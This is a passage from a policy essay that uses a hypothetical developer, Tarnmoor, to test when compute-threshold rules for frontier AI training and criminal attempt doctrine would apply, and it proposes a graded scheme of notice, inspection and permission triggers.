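Build times vary widely in real projects. According to NVIDIA, xAI built its first 100,000-chip cluster in 122 days and began training 19 days after the first rack of equipment arrived. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to one gigawatt, which is about eight times the power Tarnmoor needs. TrendForce (2026) also reported delays in Rubin chip shipments, and Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* describes satellite evidence of late construction, although the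 companies deny being behind schedule. A notice filed a year ahead will therefore often give the wrong starting date, and the developer should be able to correct it without penalty.

Tarnmoor recruits a pre-training team in March 2028, buys data in May and starts small runs on rented chips in July. On 20 November its board approves the budget for the large run, which starts on 1 February 2029. The run passes 10^26 operations on 1 March and ends on 1 May.

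### What applies at each date

Suppose, only for comparison, that it were a crime to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Tarnmoor would complete the crime on 1 March 2029. The table shows when Tarnmoor would meet each attempt test before then, if prosecutors had the company's internal plans. It also shows which AI rules would apply, assuming today's laws stay the same and each proposal has become law.

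| Date | Step | Proximity | Unequivocality | Substantial step | Laws already passed | Proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2027 | Power contract | No | No | No | None | None |
| 3 January 2028 | Chip order | No | No | Possibly | EU notice, on a broad reading | Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test |
| March 2028 | Hiring | No | No | Possibly | Nothing new | Nothing new |
| May 2028 | Data purchases | No | No | Possibly | Nothing new | Nothing new |
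| July 2028 | Small runs | No | No | Probably | Nothing new | MIRI's draft: notice of these runs |
| October 2028 | Chips arrive | No | No | Probably | Nothing new | MIRI's draft: registration; 2024 Commerce rule: notice of the large run, if it already counts as planned |
| 20 November 2028 | Board approval | No | No | Yes | EU notice by 4 December | Commerce rule: notice by 15 January; SB 1047: safety measures before the start |
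| 1 February 2029 | Large run starts | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | California, New York and arguably Illinois | MIRI's draft: ban; FRONTIER Act: arguably incident reports |
| 1 March 2029 | Run passes 10^26 | Crime complete | Crime complete | Crime complete | Illinois at the latest | FRONTIER Act at the latest |

The tests give different results for the longest time on the chip order. AI chips have lawful uses, so they aren't among the materials the Model Penal Code lists, but the list isn't exhaustive. The order would cost about $3 billion at 2025 H100 server prices, and a court that had read Tarnmoor's plans could decide that nobody spends that much without a firm purpose. The small runs strengthen the case, because a company that only wanted to serve existing models would have little reason to compare designs for a new one.

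A court applying a proximity test would look at what remained to be done. In November the landlord was still fitting out the building, and the run was 73 days away. By the evening of 31 January, the data was loaded and an engineer only had to enter a command, much as Peaslee's accomplice would only have had to light a candle. Under the dangerous proximity test, the court would also consider how serious the harm could be, so two judges who disagreed about the danger of frontier models could choose different dates.

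The unequivocality test works worst. On 1 February an observer would see 100,000 chips working on one job, which could equally be a lawful 20-day run of 6.9 × 10^25 operations. The board's budget would show which it was, but the test ignores what defendants write or say about their purpose. The start of the run is doubtful rather than a clear "no" only because the training software's settings might reveal the planned length. Illinois's law has a similar weakness because it leaves out the developer's intention.

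The two possible dates for EU notice are almost eleven months apart. To explain when a provider can foresee crossing the threshold, the European Commission quotes the Act's statement that planning includes the "upfront allocation of compute resources". A chip order looks like such an allocation, which would make the notice due by 17 January 2028. Tarnmoor could reply that it knew nothing for certain until the board voted, but that argument is weaker than it would be for a small cluster, because almost any large pre-training run on these chips would pass the 10^25 threshold within days.

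The 2024 Commerce proposal would not have covered the chip order. As printed in the Federal Register, it applied to clusters with a peak "greater than" 10^20 operations per second, and Tarnmoor's is exactly 10^20, so one more chip would have made it reportable. The Commission's guidelines give the H100 a peak of 9.89 × 10^14, so a real cluster of 100,000 H100s would also have fallen below the threshold, by about 1%. The large run would still have been reportable, in October if the managers' intention counted as a plan or in January if only the board's approval did.

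When duties begin under the state laws depends largely on what counts as starting to train. If Tarnmoor builds the large model by continuing to train one of its small ones, California's duties might begin in July 2028, because the text published by Counsel Stack adds later training to the original run and Tarnmoor already intends to pass the threshold. Otherwise they begin on 1 February 2029, and New York requires a disclosure statement by then. Illinois's audit duty would begin on 2 May at the earliest, the day after the run ends. The registration duty in the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, would begin on the same day.

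New York's earlier deadline may survive in any case. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act's sponsor has revised it and that neither the revised bill nor its two main rivals would now override stronger state laws. One rival, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before a model's release, by which time Tarnmoor's pre-training would be over.

### If the cluster is for customers

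Suppose that Tarnmoor signs the same contracts on the same dates, but only to serve customers. Rules about planned training compute correctly don't cover this case. MIRI's draft would still require registration, as it is meant to, and the Commerce proposal would have required a report if Tarnmoor had bought that one extra chip. Both results are overreach for a government that wants only to find frontier projects. The spending test should exclude Tarnmoor, because it counts only research and development. But the company classifies its own spending, so a developer with a secret training plan could also claim that its chips were for serving customers.

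A worse problem arises if Tarnmoor changes its mind a year later and decides to train a model, because it could begin within days, without a new purchase to alert officials. Data centres often outlast the plans of the companies that use them. NVIDIA is guaranteeing leases on a campus in Ohio that OpenAI will rent for 20 years, and a notice filed when those leases were signed could hardly describe what OpenAI will train there in the 2040s. A register of chips is useful for this purpose only if owners must report a change of use in advance.

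### If Tarnmoor starts from an open model

In this version, Tarnmoor downloads an open model that took 10^26 operations to train. It improves the model with reinforcement learning on 20,000 chips for 30 days. At 40% of peak, this adds 2.1 × 10^25 operations. A trigger tied to the large pre-training run would not cover this project, and neither would the Commerce proposal, because the added run is only about a fifth of 10^26.

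Under the European Commission's guidelines on modified models, whether Tarnmoor must give notice depends, oddly, on whether it can find out or estimate how much compute another company used to train the original model. Tarnmoor has added a fifth of that amount, which is below the guidelines' limit of one third, so it normally would not have to give notice, even though it has used twice the EU's basic threshold. If it could neither find out nor estimate the original figure, the limit would instead be a third of 10^25. Tarnmoor would pass that on the fifth day and would have to give notice.

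The one-third figure is only an indication, and the Commission's underlying question is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or risk. In *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), lawyers writing for Technology's Legal Edge say they have seen institutions materially change an open model's capabilities with much less than a third of its original compute. They give no names or measurements, so their account shows that the problem occurs but not how often.

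California's wording is also awkward here. If the original developer's work counts, the finished model took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train, which seems to make it a frontier model. But a frontier developer is someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing to cross the threshold, and Tarnmoor itself has used only a fifth of that amount. The state could argue that the definition incorporates the combined total. Tarnmoor would have a good reply, because the definition refers to what "the person has used". It would be better for the legislature to settle the point than to leave it to a court.

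MIRI's draft applies to this project. It bans post-training that uses more than 10^23 operations, and Tarnmoor would pass that limit in three and a half hours. The ban would also apply to a great many modest improvements to harmless models.

### If the project is cancelled

Finally, suppose the original project goes ahead until 12 December 2028, when the board cancels it because the small runs were disappointing. The chips are already in the building. The state duties never begin, because Tarnmoor has not started to train a frontier model. The EU has received notice of a model that will never exist, which does little harm. If Tarnmoor had reported the run in October under the Commerce proposal, it would have had to confirm every quarter until July 2030 that it had nothing to report.

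Attempt law would treat Tarnmoor more harshly than any of the AI rules. By November it had taken a substantial step, and the Model Penal Code's defence of renunciation might not help it. Poor experimental results make the supposed crime harder to commit, so stopping because of them may not count as voluntary. If Tarnmoor keeps the chips while it looks for a better method, it has arguably only postponed the crime. A regulator would only need to know whether Tarnmoor can start again. It could resume in weeks, because the cluster is installed and the data is stored. Its duties concerning the training run should end, but the cluster should stay on the register until Tarnmoor sells it or breaks it up.

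### A graded scheme

These examples suggest using several triggers, with the lightest duty at a step that is early and easy to date. The chip order suits that purpose better than the power contract, which doesn't fix the amount of computing and which a landlord may have signed. The supplier also has a copy of the order. *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* (Chaudhry, 2024), written on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, proposed a register of large collections of chips. The minimum size for registration could be based on the training threshold. About 32,000 chips of this speed, running at 40% of peak, can perform 10^26 operations in 90 days, so the minimum could be set at that number of chips. Tarnmoor's duty to register would then not depend on whether it had 100,000 chips.

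| Trigger | Deadline in Tarnmoor's case | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering or renting a cluster that could pass 10^26 operations in 90 days | 17 January 2028, two weeks after the order | One-page notice of the chips, site and expected use, with updates before the use changes |
| Approving training that will take a model past 10^26 operations in total | 4 December 2028, two weeks after approval, and in any case at least 45 days before the start | Notice of planned compute and dates; keeping the results of small runs |
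| Being ready to start the large run | Before 1 February 2029 | Inspection of security, isolation and the means of stopping the run; officials can delay it only for a specific defect |
| Being ready to begin large-scale reinforcement learning or internal use | From May 2029 | Permission, based on tests of the base model |

The second duty should count training by earlier developers, so that it covers Tarnmoor's work on the open model. To spare people who make small changes, it could exempt a company that did not train the original model unless the company plans to add more than 10^25 operations. Some modifications the lawyers described would still fall outside the duty. It would be sensible for the European Commission to cover those by using its power to designate a model individually.

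Requiring permission at the first step instead would be expensive. Phillips-Robins estimates in *The Compute Coalition* that delaying a 100-megawatt American data centre by a year costs more than $500 million over its lifetime. At the same rate, Tarnmoor's site would lose about $650 million, and in January 2027 officials would have nothing to judge except that a company wanted electricity. The 45-day interval in the second duty could also cost $216 million, at an assumed $2 per chip-hour, if Tarnmoor's chips sat idle throughout. A company can usually avoid that loss by approving the run while builders are still finishing the site, as Tarnmoor did, or by using the chips for other work.

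The most damaging objection is that Tarnmoor is unusual. It has to buy a cluster, so it passes through every step in order and leaves a record with its suppliers. OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, and Tarnmoor's whole run would have needed less than 6% of them. A company of OpenAI's size can start such a run without a new building or a new chip order. It also buys chips so often that officials would learn very little from one more notice. The early warning therefore works best for newcomers, even though the largest developers are more likely to build the most dangerous models.

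For those developers, nearly everything depends on the second duty, and they control the evidence for it. A board can delay its formal approval or approve a general research budget that never mentions a particular run. The 45-day rule discourages late approval, and cluster logs would show whether a run had started without notice, but only afterwards, which may be too late if the model is dangerous during training. Officials could reduce that risk by putting the largest developers under standing registration instead of the chip notices and inspecting their clusters regularly. That would burden companies more than notice would, whether or not they were planning a new model.
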